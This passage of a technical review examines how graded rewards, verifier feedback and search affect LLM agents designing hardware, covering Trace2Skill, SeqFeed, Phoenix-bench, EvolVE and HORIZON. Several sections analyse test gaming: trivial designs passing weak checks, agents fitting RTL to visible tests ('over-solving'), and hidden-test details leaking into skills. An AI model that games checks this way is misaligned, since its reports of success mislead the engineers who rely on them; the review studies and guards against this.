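Proof obligations fit the idea less well than they seem to. In the array search, a one-line program that always returns the array's length satisfies the first two rules without looking at the array, and fails only the third. A correct loop that lacks the invariant about earlier positions scores no better on the postconditions, because the verifier can't prove the third rule. Formal checks of RTL have the same weakness, since the arbiter that never grants anything provably satisfies one of its three rules.

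A training system can remove checks that an agent would pass without doing any work. For annotation repair, Ma and colleagues dropped the obligations that the verifier could already prove without annotations. They also tested whether the agent's annotations were strong enough to prove each annotation in a reference proof. But the graded reward gained only 1.5 points on this task, so careful filtering of the checks did not guarantee a large benefit.

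A third explanation is the critic. Li and colleagues limit their conclusion to methods without one, and an accurate critic could reward the useful steps in a rollout that fails. Yang and colleagues also trained with GRPO, which has no critic, on the same tasks with the same graded reward. That model solved 51.7% of the benchmark after 10 updates and again after 20, while the model trained with a critic solved 56.2% after 10 and stayed above 55% after that. The difference at 10 updates is four tasks out of 89, only slightly more than they saw between repeated tests of one checkpoint, and they tested the GRPO run only twice. But graded rewards can help without a critic, as they did for Ma and colleagues, VeRPO and HERO. A critic also can't correct a bad reward. If the final score overrates a design with the wrong architecture, an accurate critic learns to predict that inflated score.

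How the tasks were made may matter as much as the algorithm. Li and colleagues used existing test suites, which were written to check whether a program is correct, not to measure how close it is. Yang and colleagues generated tasks with partial credit in mind, then had a language model audit them. The model rejected tasks with requirements missing from the instructions, leaked tests, shortcuts to the solution, or a verifier too weak to confirm that the goal was met. In its first full pass, it accepted 5,902 tasks, rejected 5,847 and marked 3,251 as borderline. Yang and colleagues then repaired the instructions of 6,875 tasks and audited them again.

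The audit may not have made much difference. After 70 updates, an earlier run on 37,484 unaudited generated tasks had reached 59.9%, and the run on audited tasks had reached 61.8%, a difference of two benchmark tasks. Both sets had verifiers with separate assertions, so the experiment provides little evidence about how much that design helped.

Training also depends on which rollouts the system keeps. To save time, Yang and colleagues started 560 rollouts for each update, used the first 512 to finish and cancelled the other 48. The cancelled rollouts tended to come from the hardest tasks, where partial credit should be most useful. An RTL system that did the same would tend to discard the designs with the longest simulations.

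To build such a set of tasks for RTL, developers would have to write a separate check for each rule in the specification, whereas many testbenches print only a single verdict. They would also have to look for requirements that appear only in the reference design, such as which unit wins the arbiter's first tie after a reset. An audit like the one for T1 should reject a task with such a requirement or repair its instructions, because otherwise an agent would lose reward for breaking a rule it couldn't have known.

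## Does dense feedback help a hardware agent whose model is not retrained?

Dense feedback seems to help hardware agents whose models are not retrained, and the diagnostic text probably helps more than the partial scores. An agent that is told why a build failed can fix the problem in the same rollout, so nobody has to turn that information into a good reward. The size of the benefit is harder to judge, because in most of these experiments the feedback comes from the same verifier that later decides whether the design passes.

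The most direct test is Du and Pinckney's Trace2Skill experiment, published in May 2026. They ran the same agent with and without a feedback tool, and with and without a process that improves its written instructions.

### Improving the instructions instead of the model

The agent is Claude Opus 4.6 with tools for reading files, editing RTL, compiling and simulating. It has up to 30 turns per rollout. Its weights stay fixed while the "skill", a document of instructions that the system adds to the agent's prompt, changes. For example, a skill can include instructions to read all the submodules before connecting them, or to compile and simulate after each small edit.

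Du and Pinckney improve the skill through an evolutionary search. Each of five generations tests four versions of the skill with four rollouts each, for a total of 80 rollouts per task. After each generation:

1. A program scores the four versions and selects the best one.
2. GPT-5 reads the records of all 16 rollouts and summarises what helped and what went wrong.
3. Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses this summary to write new versions of the selected skill.
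4. A program repairs or rejects versions that contradict themselves, reveal hidden test files or recommend tools that the agent doesn't have.

The selected skill also enters the next generation unchanged, so the system tests it again alongside its revisions.

The search runs separately for each task, because earlier tests suggested that a skill shared between such different tasks transfers poorly. An evolved skill is therefore more like notes on one task than general advice on writing RTL.

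### What the feedback tool returns

In two of the four conditions, the agent has the feedback tool described earlier, which reports whether the current design passes, how many tests it passes, the phase in which it failed and a short hint. The agent can call the tool up to three times per rollout, and only when it has edited the code, the edited code compiles, and something has changed since the last call. These requirements keep the agent from using calls on errors its own compiler would catch.

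The tool runs the final verifier on a private copy of the agent's files. It removes the test source, the raw logs, the hidden file paths and the reference solution from the result. The agent can therefore find out whether its design passes the tests before it submits, but it can't read them.

### The four conditions

Du and Pinckney first ran the agent with its original skill on 24 long agentic tasks from CVDP. It solved nine, and they chose eight of the 15 it failed for the main experiment.

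| Condition | Rollouts | Success rate | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original skill, no feedback tool | 32 | 0% | 0 of 8 |
| Original skill with feedback tool | 32 | 12.5% | 2 of 8 |
| Evolved skills, no feedback tool | 640 | 27.0% | 3 of 8 |
| Evolved skills with feedback tool | 640 | 33.6% | 6 of 8 |

The numbers of solved tasks in the table aren't all comparable, because the original skill had four rollouts per task and the evolved skills had 80. An agent that succeeds in 3% of its rollouts has about an 11% chance of solving a task at least once in four tries, and a 91% chance in 80. With 76 more rollouts, the original skill might have solved some of the tasks that only the evolved skills solved.

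The 0% in the first row is also partly due to task selection, since tasks were included only if the original agent failed them. An agent that succeeds 10% of the time on a task will still fail four times in a row about 66% of the time. Four more rollouts under identical conditions would produce at least one success about 34% of the time. The 12.5% with the feedback tool comes from four successful rollouts on two tasks, so this comparison is weak evidence that the tool helped.

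The comparison between the two evolved conditions is much better controlled, because both had 640 rollouts, the same tasks and the same search procedure. The feedback tool raised the success rate by 6.6 percentage points and doubled the number of solved tasks. But both searches, including the one without the tool, used a graded progress score to help choose between skills, so the comparison tests the tool and not dense feedback in general.

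### Where the extra successes came from

The three tasks that only the agent with feedback solved were:

- NoobsCpu, which involves completing an 8-bit processor, with 35 successes in 80 rollouts
- 802.11a, which involves changing a decoder in a Wi-Fi receiver, with 11 successes
- a PCIe task about merging pulses, with one success

PCIe is the bus that connects components such as graphics cards to a processor. Without feedback, the evolved skills never succeeded on these tasks.

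In 640 rollouts, a rounded success rate of 27.0% can only mean 173 successes, and 33.6% can only mean 215. Of those 215 successes, 47 were on the newly solved tasks and 168 were on the others.

| Tasks | Rollouts per condition | Successes without feedback | Successes with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoobsCpu | 80 | 0 | 35 |
| 802.11a | 80 | 0 | 11 |
| PCIe pulse merging | 80 | 0 | 1 |
| Three tasks solved in both conditions | 240 | 173 | 168 |
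| Two tasks solved in neither | 160 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 640 | 173 | 215 |

The tool made no visible difference on the three tasks that the agent could solve without feedback. The agent succeeded on them 72% of the time without the tool and 70% with it. This agrees with Du and Pinckney's plot of task-by-task results, from which they conclude that feedback made more of the hard tasks solvable but didn't help uniformly.

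Most of the overall gain came from NoobsCpu. Excluding that task, the success rates would be 30.9% without feedback and 32.1% with it. The single PCIe success could easily be luck. If the agent's true success rate on that task were 1 in 80 both with and without feedback, it would have about a 37% chance of no successes in 80 rollouts.

The 11 successes on 802.11a would be too many to dismiss in this way if the rollouts were independent, but they weren't. All later skills in a search descend from skills that did well earlier, so one lucky early version can affect dozens of later rollouts. Each condition had only one search per task, so the results don't show how much a second search would differ from the first.

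### From a failed build to a working processor

The NoobsCpu task requires a top-level module that connects four existing blocks, which fetch instructions, decode them, execute them and hold the registers. The agent could write this module and successfully compile and simulate it in its own workspace, but the feedback tool then reported that the design failed to compile in the final verifier.

This can happen because the agent and the verifier may give the Verilog compiler different lists of files to read. If a file is both on the list and included by another file, the compiler can read the same module twice and return an error. If the file is neither listed nor included, the module is missing. On NoobsCpu, the problem involved a file of assertions and a file of shared definitions. The agent changed how its code included them and tried again until the tool reported a pass.

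In one rollout from the fifth generation, the agent made 30 tool calls. It read the skill and the project files, wrote the top-level module, compiled, simulated and asked for feedback. It then went through two more rounds of editing, compiling, simulating and asking for feedback, and the final design passed.

GPT-5 used such cases to write lessons for the next skill, including an instruction to compile the assertions file exactly once. Later rollouts could then start with information that had taken several feedback calls to find in earlier ones.

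All 35 successful NoobsCpu rollouts used the tool, but the failed ones may have used it just as often. The 80 failures without the tool are stronger evidence that the agent needed it.

It is less clear that evolving the skill helped on this task. The agent succeeded in 6 of 16 rollouts (38%) in the fourth generation and 9 of 16 (56%) in the fifth. The other 20 successes must have come from the 48 rollouts in the first three generations (about 42%). The success rate therefore didn't rise steadily, although the best skill improved from three successes in four rollouts to four in four. Having the tool may have mattered more here than the lessons accumulated from using it.

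The dense feedback that helped the agent on NoobsCpu was frequent and detailed, but it gave no partial credit because the final verifier contains only one test. That test is a smoke test, a quick check that the processor basically runs, so a design that passes it could still execute some instructions incorrectly.

### A decoder with three failing tests

The partial count was more informative on the 802.11a task. The agent had to change a Viterbi decoder, which reconstructs the most likely original bits from a noisy signal. In one fourth-generation rollout, it edited the decoder, compiled it and ran its own simulation before calling the feedback tool. The tool reported that three of five tests failed with the maximum message length set to 192 bits.

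The agent then returned to the RTL and ran more simulations, but the published trace doesn't show this rollout passing. Other rollouts failed all five tests, and successful ones passed all five. The agents' later reasoning refers to the 192-bit setting, mismatched output bits and the decoder's timing, so the feedback clearly affected what they worked on.

After comparing the rollouts, GPT-5 concluded that many agents had failed because they trusted testbenches they had written themselves. Some of these testbenches used different parameters from the final verifier, and others timed out. This is a useful lesson to include in a skill, because an agent that misunderstands the specification can make the same mistake in both the design and the testbench.

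Two of the 11 successful rollouts didn't call the tool, so Du and Pinckney conclude that feedback wasn't necessary for every success. But those two rollouts may still have benefited from it indirectly, since their skills could include lessons from earlier feedback.

The PCIe success followed a similar course. The design passed the agent's own tests for merging pulses, but the tool reported failures in the hidden tests. After further edits, a version with a registered output passed them. A register delays an output, so the earlier version may have failed only because of its timing.

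### Choosing the next skill

Partial progress also affects which skill survives each generation. For every valid skill, the selection score is

selection score = success rate + ε × U

where U is a secondary score between 0 and 1 and ε is a small constant. An invalid skill, or one whose text has become much worse than the original's, gets −1.

With R rollouts per skill and a single task, ε = 0.49/R. Here R is 4, so ε is 0.1225. One generation on NoobsCpu produced a skill that succeeded in three of four rollouts and had a secondary score of 0.559. Its selection score was

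0.75 + 0.1225 × 0.559 ≈ 0.818

One more success in four rollouts raises the success rate by 0.25. The secondary score adds at most 0.1225, so a skill with one more success always scores higher, even if its U is 0 and the other skill's U is 1. The same holds for any number of rollouts R, because each success adds 1/R and the secondary score adds at most 0.49/R. This avoids the earlier problem with habits A and B, where a large test pass fraction could make up for never producing a correct design.

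U is mostly a measure of how the agent behaved. For each rollout, a program first calculates

base progress = 0.40V + 0.20X + 0.15H + 0.15E + 0.10η

- V is progress on the verifier's tests.
- X is the phase the agent reached, from inspecting files to simulating.
- H is how well it followed the project's visible test conventions.
- E is the quality of its edits.
- η is how efficiently it used its turns.

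The program then lowers this number by up to 45% if the agent edited or tested the wrong files. This penalty matters on NoobsCpu, whose repository has files with the same name in different directories.

A skill's four rollouts can vary a lot, so U depends mainly on a cautious estimate of their mean progress m:

cautious estimate = m − 1.96σ/√R

where σ is the standard deviation of the four progress scores. For the skill in the example, m was 0.678 and σ about 0.25. The cautious estimate was therefore about 0.43, so one good rollout among three bad ones wouldn't make a skill look reliable. U gives this estimate a weight of 0.60, the plain mean 0.20, and a rating of the skill's text 0.20. The rating depends mainly on whether the text covers the lessons from earlier rollouts and has evidence for its advice.

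These weights give U = 0.515 for the example, not the 0.559 in the log, so the program that ran the experiment may have used a slightly different formula. The difference changes the selection score by only about 0.005 and wouldn't have affected the choice.

The rule keeps partial scores from overriding success, but a skill can still be selected by luck. With only four rollouts per skill, small differences in success rate are mostly noise. If two skills have true success rates of 50% and 40%, the worse one will have more successes in about 26% of comparisons. Testing the selected skill again in the next generation helps, since a lucky skill will probably do worse the second time.

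### Does the progress score measure progress?

Du and Pinckney tested the progress score on 96 rollouts of the original agent and found a correlation of 0.90 with success. They also report an AUC of 0.982, which means a randomly chosen successful rollout scored higher than a randomly chosen failed one 98.2% of the time. They take this as evidence that the score can guide the search when every rollout fails.

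However, the score gives the most weight to V, the verifier's result. Suppose two rollouts get 0.8 on every other component and edit only the right files. If one fails every test and the other passes them all, their scores are 0.48 and 0.88. The 0.40 difference comes entirely from the outcome the score is supposed to predict.

The NoobsCpu records suggest that this happens on a task with one test. In the fifth generation, V averaged 0.563, which matches 9 successes in 16 rollouts (0.5625), so V was apparently 1 for each success and 0 for each failure.

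A high correlation with success also doesn't show that the score ranks failed rollouts correctly, which is its only use when no skill succeeds. Testing this would require checking whether failed rollouts with higher scores were closer to a correct design, or whether the skills behind them succeeded more often later. The test on the 96 rollouts checks neither, because it compares only successes with failures. Easy tasks could also raise the correlation by producing both high progress scores and many successes, but this wouldn't help rank attempts at a hard task.

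The fourth generation on NoobsCpu is a small example of the score's limits. The log includes the selection scores for all four skills, so each secondary score can be calculated by subtracting the success rate from the selection score and dividing the result by 0.1225.

| Successes in four rollouts | Selection score | Secondary score U |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.818 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.557 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.294 | 0.36 |
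| 0 | 0.050 | 0.41 |

The skill that never succeeded had a higher secondary score than the one that succeeded once. The secondary score and the success rate can therefore rank skills differently, and giving U a larger weight could have changed the overall ranking. With so few rollouts, the single success could have been a fluke, so this doesn't prove that the secondary score was wrong.

### Feedback from the final verifier

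The gain from the feedback tool is hard to interpret mainly because the tool runs the final verifier. An agent without the tool submits one design and never learns the result, while an agent with it can check up to three versions against the final tests and submit one that passes. Even a tool that returned only pass or fail would therefore help. If each version had an independent 10% chance of passing, checking three versions and submitting a fourth if they all failed would raise the chance of success from 10% to 34%.

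Real revisions aren't independent, so this isn't an estimate of the actual effect. But a fifth condition with three plain pass/fail checks would have shown how much of the gain came from the extra checks and how much from the test count, failure phase and hint. The NoobsCpu task suggests that the diagnostic content mattered, because the agent needed to know that the build had failed rather than the processor's logic, but one task isn't enough to establish this.

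Information about the hidden tests can also accumulate in the skill. With 80 rollouts and three calls each, a search can make up to 240 calls to the final verifier on one task. The sanitising program stops a skill from revealing hidden files, but still allows lessons about how the verifier builds the project or which settings it uses. For example, one lesson on NoobsCpu was to use the tool to infer the expected wiring and instance names. Some of this information may have belonged in the task description.

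Du and Pinckney used no held-out tasks. They calculate the success rates for the evolved skills from the same rollouts they used to evolve them, and they state that they weren't testing generalisation. The lessons come from the same task on which the agent is then tested, which makes success easier. But the success rates also include early skills and bad revisions, so the final skill may have a higher success rate than the average.

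Whether this matters depends on the use. Solving six of eight hard tasks is a useful result for an engineer who has a trustworthy verifier and needs one working design, because they can run the search until something passes. The search takes up to 80 rollouts of 30 turns for each task. The experiment provides much less evidence for someone who wants a skill that helps with future tasks, or whose final tests really are unavailable.

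Zheng and colleagues recommend reporting how much feedback and how many iterations an agent had, and measuring correctness with tests or properties withheld during repair. *When to Test, Repair, or Regenerate* (2026) describes a system that follows the second recommendation. Its model writes both the RTL and the testbenches, and chooses between designs using only the public specification and the output of local tools. The official testbench runs once, on the final choice, so an improvement can't come from repeated access to it.

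### What the diagnostic text adds

*SeqFeed* (Du, Niu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that richer feedback content helps. All its agents could simulate their designs and read the error messages, and some also had tools for finding out what happened inside the circuit. The comparison therefore doesn't depend on giving one group more access to the final tests.

One tool, SeQuery, searches a waveform for particular events. The other, SeGraph, traces a signal back through the code and the clock cycles that determined its value. In one example, an agent writes a circuit to add up a stream of numbers, but the inputs 5 and 10 produce 20 instead of 15. The error message shows only this mismatch.

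The agent uses SeGraph to find that the output is the running sum plus the current input. It then asks for both values in the cycle when the last input arrives:

```sql
select cycle, sum, in_data where accept = 1 and last = 1
```

Both are 10, so the final addition is right, but the running sum should have been 5. Tracing the sum shows that the circuit adds an input whenever one is present, even if the circuit has not accepted it. The agent changes that condition and the simulation passes. Without the tools, it would have had to guess at the cause, edit the code and try again.

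Du and colleagues tested 256 design tasks with three models, DeepSeek Flash, DeepSeek Pro and MiniMax M3, each with and without a reasoning mode. Using SeQuery and SeGraph together raised the success rate in all six settings. The gains ranged from 8.7 percentage points for DeepSeek Pro in reasoning mode (60.4% to 69.1%) to 18.3 points for DeepSeek Flash in reasoning mode (53.0% to 71.3%). SeQuery alone added 2.2 to 6.1 points, and SeGraph alone added 2.1 to 9.2. In every setting, the two tools together added more than the sum of their separate gains, probably because knowing which signal to examine is of limited use without knowing its value, and vice versa.

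More attempts weren't a good substitute for better information. With only error messages, DeepSeek Flash in reasoning mode gained 46.5 points in its first 100,000 tokens per task and about 7 more in the next 679,000. With the tools, it gained 57.8 points in the first 100,000 tokens and 13.5 after that.

The extra tools can slow early progress. After 10,000 tokens, MiniMax M3 without reasoning had solved 13.5% of the tasks using error messages alone and 6.1% with the tools. By the end, it had solved 41.7% with error messages alone and 57.0% with the tools. A team with a very small token budget might prefer error messages alone.

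Other systems also suggest that an agent needs to know more than whether a simulation failed. *Veri-Sure* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 had a success rate of 76.6% alone and 78.0% with a simple loop of simulator feedback. A larger system reached 93.3% by finding when a signal first goes wrong, identifying the code responsible and limiting edits to that code. Removing formal verification lowered its success rate on hard problems from 85.1% to 73.1%. In *FormalRTL* (2026), removing the counterexamples from failed proofs hurt the debugging agent more than removing any other component, although that test used only one module.

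### Larger gains on Phoenix-bench

Zou and colleagues found a much larger effect on Phoenix-bench's 511 repair tasks. Two of the three models they tested with feedback, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, are newer than the one in Trace2Skill. Each agent first tried to repair the repository without feedback, then read the log from the verifier's simulator and could revise its repair once.

| Agent and model | Success rate without the log | Success rate with the log |
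|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 | 38.6% | 84.0% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 82.0% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 75.9% |

These gains of 42 to 45 points are much larger than the 1.4 points that Claude Code gained from a list of the files to change. Zou and colleagues attribute the difference to the log's detail. The log can show the faulty line and module, and the value or signal width that the test expected.

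The experiment has the same weakness as Trace2Skill because the log comes from the verifier that judges the repair. The benchmark's test output also contains summaries of the files and lines that the developers changed in their fix. If those summaries were in the logs that the agents read, part of the gain came from seeing where the developers had changed the code.

The agents with feedback also had a second chance to edit, and no condition tested a second chance without the log. The extra chance itself may have helped most on the 94 tasks where Claude Code had initially changed no hardware code. With the log, it solved 73 of these (78%). But it also solved 50 of the 72 tasks (69%) where it had edited all the right files and still got the repair wrong. A second attempt without the log seems unlikely to fix that many.

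The log helped less with problems in the build environment and tools, where it turned about 60% of the failures into successes. In those cases, the simulator may be part of the problem, and its log can be misleading or empty.

These results make it unlikely that feedback helped only because Claude Opus 4.6 was too weak to manage without it. However, they don't replicate Trace2Skill, because the agents had no evolving instructions and the tasks were different. The run in which Yu and colleagues let GPT-5.3 revise its designs against the acceptance tests doesn't replicate it either. *MIND-Skill* (2026) re-implements a different method also called Trace2Skill, and tests it on using apps and calling functions rather than designing hardware.

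## Can partial scores pick the right design from many candidates?

Partial scores can help a search reach a correct design sooner, but they can't make up for a final test that accepts wrong designs. A program can sample many designs from a fixed model, score each one, and either return the best or have the model revise it. If the final test is weak, sampling more designs does not help either.

### Continuing from a failed design

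The simplest search samples designs independently until one passes and discards the failures. A graded score lets the search build on the failures. Hsin, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of doing this in *EvolVE*. Each candidate's score is the fraction of tests it passes, or −100,000 if it fails to compile or simulate.

One method has the model write 60 different ideas for the architecture, implement each, and revise each implementation four times, for 300 designs in total. The other is Monte Carlo tree search, in which every revision becomes a child of the design it came from. The search starts at the first design and repeatedly moves to the child with the highest value of

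mean score of the child and its descendants + 1.4 × √(visits to the parent) ÷ (1 + visits to the child)

When the search reaches a design with no children, the model revises that design, the testbench scores the revision, and the program adds the score to the totals of all the new design's ancestors.

The second term favours branches that the search has rarely tried. In the earlier multiplier example, the nearly correct pipeline passed 40% of the tests and the design with the wrong architecture passed 80%, so a search that always revised the top scorer would never return to the pipeline. The second term could change that. Suppose the search has visited the parent nine times, the wrong architecture six times and the pipeline twice, and the two branches' means are still 0.8 and 0.4. The wrong architecture's value is 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 and the pipeline's is 0.4 + 1.4 = 1.8, so the model revises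 the pipeline next.

The compile penalty works against this. If the program follows the published formula, one failed compile in ten visits lowers a branch's mean score to about −10,000. The second term can't exceed about 12 in a search of 300 designs, so the search leaves that branch for any sibling whose designs all compiled, even if those designs pass no tests.

### From mismatches to a score

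Hsin and colleagues also built a program that writes testbenches without a language model, which they call structured testbench generation. It works in three steps:

1. It sorts the design's inputs by name into clocks and resets, control signals, and data.
2. It tries every value of a control signal up to eight bits wide and random values of wider ones. For data, it combines random values with corner cases such as zero and the maximum.
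3. It runs the design next to a trusted reference, compares the outputs after resets and shortly after clock edges, and reports the share of test vectors on which they agree.

A testbench can try every control value and still miss a fault. Suppose it repeatedly steps the arbiter's two requests through 00, 01, 10 and 11, one cycle each. Every tie comes just after unit 1 has won, so the correct arbiter grants unit 0 each time, and the faulty arbiter that always favours unit 0 passes. Holding each combination for two cycles would expose the fault. *Structured Testbench Generation for LLM-Driven HDL Design and Verification-Oriented Data Curation* (Huang, Kao and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version of the program that holds each control setting while it tries several data values.

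The later version also handles state machines, where random inputs may never reach the deeper states. On a circuit that detects a specific 15-bit sequence, random inputs never reached the last four of 15 states. The later version extracts the state machine from the code and applies the inputs needed for each transition, and it covered all 30 transitions.

Both versions normally need a reference design. That works for benchmarks and for optimising existing circuits, but an engineer who wants a new circuit usually has no reference.

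### How much the search gains

Hsin and colleagues compared tree search with independent sampling on VerilogEval v2, giving both the same number of designs per problem. These runs didn't use the structured testbenches.

| Model | Solved within 15, independent | Solved within 15, tree search | Solved within 300, independent | Solved within 300, tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.0% | 94.2% | 95.5% | 98.1% |
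| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.9% | 89.7% | 94.2% | 96.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 72.4% | 77.6% | 80.1% | 87.8% |
| SiliconMind-7B | 82.1% | 84.0% | 91.7% | 92.3% |

After 300 designs, tree search solved more of VerilogEval's 156 problems than starting afresh each time. It did so with every model, by between 1 and 12 problems. On RTLLM v2, it led by 4 to 12 percentage points. With only 15 designs, however, GPT-OSS-120B did better on VerilogEval by starting afresh each time.

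These results show that revising designs can beat resampling them, but they don't show that the graded score caused the improvement. The model also gets an error message or a summary of the design it is revising, and that text may matter more than the score. A tree search with the same text but a pass/fail score would separate the effect of the text from that of the graded score.

The closest thing to such a test is a comparison of testbenches. On a corrected version of VerilogEval v2, structured testbenches reduced the average number of designs DeepSeek-R1 needed from 4.78 to 2.49, and its average output from 38,818 tokens to 15,440. The share of problems solved within 300 designs stayed about the same. Huang and colleagues later ran a similar search with four models. On problems that took more than one design, the structured testbenches lowered the average number of designs by 14% to 47%.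 But the structured testbenches differed in their test inputs and the timing of their comparisons as well as in the detail of the score, so the gain may come from better tests rather than partial credit.

### When a weak test makes the choice

Suppose that 1% of a model's designs are correct, that every correct design passes the test, and that 5% of the wrong ones pass too. The share of passing designs that are correct is

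0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 17%

With 64 independent samples, the chance that at least one design passes is 1 − (1 − 0.0595)^64, or about 98%. But the design the search returns will be wrong about five times in six. Sampling 1,000 designs would produce about 10 correct designs and 50 wrong ones that pass, so the share of passing designs that are correct would still be 17%. The partial score can't pick out the correct ones, because all the passing designs have a perfect score.

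A stronger test does help:

| Wrong designs that pass the test | Some design passes, out of 64 | Passing designs that are correct | Search returns a correct design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | almost 100% | 6% | 6% |
| 5% | 98% | 17% | 16% |
| 0.5% | 62% | 67% | 41% |
| 0.1% | 51% | 91% | 46% |
| None | 47% | 100% | 47% |

The search looks worse under stronger tests because it more often returns no design. But an engineer can respond to that, for example by sampling more designs, whereas a wrong design that passes looks like a success.

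The first two rows are realistic. Huang and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B write about ten correct and ten incorrect variants of each VerilogEval reference design, 3,046 in all. Testbenches that the same model wrote and refined gave the wrong result for 285 of them, and the structured testbenches for 76. Nearly all the errors that Huang and colleagues explain were wrong designs that passed, at least 242 with the model's testbenches and all 76 with the structured ones. If half of the variants were wrong, the model's testbenches passed about 16% of the wrong designs and the structured ones about 5%. But the variants were deliberate alterations of a correct design, and a model's natural mistakes may be easier or harder to catch.

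A second test helps only if it catches mistakes the first one misses. Two independent tests that each pass 5% of the wrong designs would together pass 0.25%, and 80% of the designs that passed both would be correct. But two testbenches that rely on random inputs tend to miss the same rare cases.

The calculation also assumes independent samples. A search that revises designs until they pass can raise both the share of designs that are correct and the share of wrong designs that pass. If revision doubled the share of correct designs to 2% but let 20% of wrong designs pass, only about 9% of passing designs would be correct.

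### Diagnostics during repair, hidden tests for the score

This is the main difficulty with the 100% result that Yu and colleagues reported for GPT-5.3. Their system, HORIZON, treats each task as a version-controlled repository. The user describes the goal and how to test it, and an agent turns that description into a project with an evaluator and a rule for accepting a version. Each time GPT-5.3 revises the design, the system commits the new version if it passes and logs the failure if it doesn't.

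GPT-5.3 receives detailed, frequent feedback, but what is kept depends only on whether it passes or fails. This is stricter than Trace2Skill's selection rule, which could use partial progress to break ties between equally successful skills.

Across all suites, 47.8% of tasks passed after the first iteration. That is not a fair measure of GPT-5.3's first attempts, since an agent that expects more iterations can leave debugging for later. The reported 100% also includes a task from the ChipBench suite that never passed, which Yu and colleagues excuse because its specification and test disagree.

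The whole run used 210 million tokens, 91% of them cached input. Code completion, the category that needed 82 iterations, used more than a quarter of the total. Once a design passed, the system stopped working on it, even if the tests it had written were incomplete. In the category where the agent wrote testbench inputs, average coverage was 97.9% when the last task passed.

Yu and colleagues claim only that the agent converged under the feedback it was shown, because the same evaluator guided the repairs and judged them. After reading dozens of failure logs, an agent may have fitted its RTL to the tests it saw instead of the specification. They call this over-solving, and that evaluator can't detect it.

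They propose that future benchmarks keep the useful logs during repair but calculate the final score with a check the agent hasn't seen, such as a hidden set of randomised tests, an independent reference model, an equivalence check or a different simulator configuration. They also want benchmarks to record which feedback the agent read. In the example with 64 samples, scoring with the visible test would give a 98% success rate, while a perfect hidden check would give 16%.

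The software benchmark SWE-bench already withholds its tests until the agent submits a patch. The proposal for hardware would give the agent more help than SWE-bench does, but it requires a second verifier for every task. The hidden verifier also can't be used during the search, whereas Trace2Skill's feedback tool relies on the final verifier.

### Ranking designs that already work

Two other systems check designs for correctness and use graded scores to rank only those that pass. *RTLScout* (Arnold, Amaudruz and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent, based on GLM 5.2, that makes working circuits smaller or faster. Each evaluation compiles the design, checks it for suspicious code, simulates it, and then synthesises it and measures its area and delay. The agent sees how many checks failed, but the system saves a design as the best so far only if no checks failed.

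In one such result, a multiplier failed 4,185 of 18,874,371 checks. It would have a test pass fraction of 99.98% even though it is broken.

After each run, the best design can enter a small pool that supplies starting points for later runs. A design is chosen from the pool with probability proportional to e^(−z), where z is its cost minus the pool's mean cost, divided by the pool's standard deviation. As in GRPO, this division removes the scale of the cost differences. In a pool of two, the size that Arnold and colleagues used for their multiplier, z is always −1 for the better design and +1 for the other. The search therefore picks the better one about 88% of the time, whether it is 1% smaller or half the size.

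On a 16-bit floating-point multiplier, the full system reduced the smallest area from 116 to 77 µm² and the shortest delay from 1,530 to 949 picoseconds. These two results came from different designs. A logic optimiser run on the original design without the agent reached 89 µm² and 1,000 picoseconds, so the agent accounts for only part of the improvement.

The evidence that this multiplier is correct is unusually strong. The search's testbench covered about 19 million input pairs, or 0.4% of all possible pairs. Arnold and colleagues then ran gate-level simulations of every multiplier on their final trade-off curve, using all 2^32 pairs. This took 10.3 core-hours and cost $0.41, out of $65 for the whole project. For 14 other circuits, they used equivalence checks, or a million test vectors if the circuit was a 32-bit multiplier. They did this re-checking themselves. They report only the designs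 that survived it, so their results don't show how many wrong designs the search's testbench had accepted.

*Meta-RTL* (2026) compares its own system with a competitor, RTLScout, on 20 designs. It reports a mean score for timing and area of 0.263 for its own system and 0.151 for RTLScout, although RTLScout's circuits were smaller on 12 of the designs. Meta-RTL was developed using these 20 designs, which gives it an advantage, and the comparison covers quality, not correctness.

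*SparseCraft* (Samartha, Chakraborty et al., 2026) applies the same principle to a larger system. Claude Opus 5.5 adjusts an accelerator for sparse matrices, which are mostly zeros, together with the software that runs on it. A design counts only after it passes the configuration-rule check, builds, runs in a cycle-accurate simulation, matches every output bit for bit and completes synthesis. The agent can't edit the evaluation code, and the system checks before each iteration that it is unchanged.

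Samartha and colleagues score each design as 1 divided by the product of its energy, delay and area, so higher is better. After 15 evaluations, two versions of the agent had reached 159 and 164 times the original accelerator's score. The best of three expert configurations reached 77 times that score, random search 65 times and a standard statistical optimiser 18 times.

Each method ran only once, and the agent got hints that the search programs didn't. Its prompts mentioned that keeping one matrix on the chip and using a smaller memory improve results, and both changes contributed to its best designs. None of the agent's proposals failed a check, probably because every change was a parameter or a software option, so the experiment provides little evidence about picking correct designs from among faulty ones.

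The score also rewarded designs that suited only one workload. On part of a language model's weights, the designs tuned for the first workload improved performance per watt by less than 20%, while the best expert configuration improved it by a factor of 3.4. All of these designs computed the right answer, but an engineer who used the score to choose a general accelerator would have picked the wrong one.

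### Which checks to run first

If every check is a strict gate, the order doesn't change which designs survive, only how long the search takes. For independent checks, the fastest order goes from the lowest to the highest value of

time per check ÷ share of designs it rejects

For example, suppose that compiling takes 1 second and rejects 20% of designs, simulation takes 10 seconds and rejects 70% of the rest, and synthesis takes 50 minutes. The average time per design is 1 + 0.8 × 10 + 0.24 × 3,000 = 729 seconds. Synthesising every design first would take over 3,000 seconds per design. Part of the order is fixed because a design has to compile before it can run.

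The same reasoning makes strong correctness tests practical. In the example with 64 samples and a 5% error rate, only about four designs pass the weak test. Running a perfect but slow check on those four raises the chance of returning a correct design from 16% to 47%, the same as running it on all 64. The formal audits in the next section can serve as this slow check.

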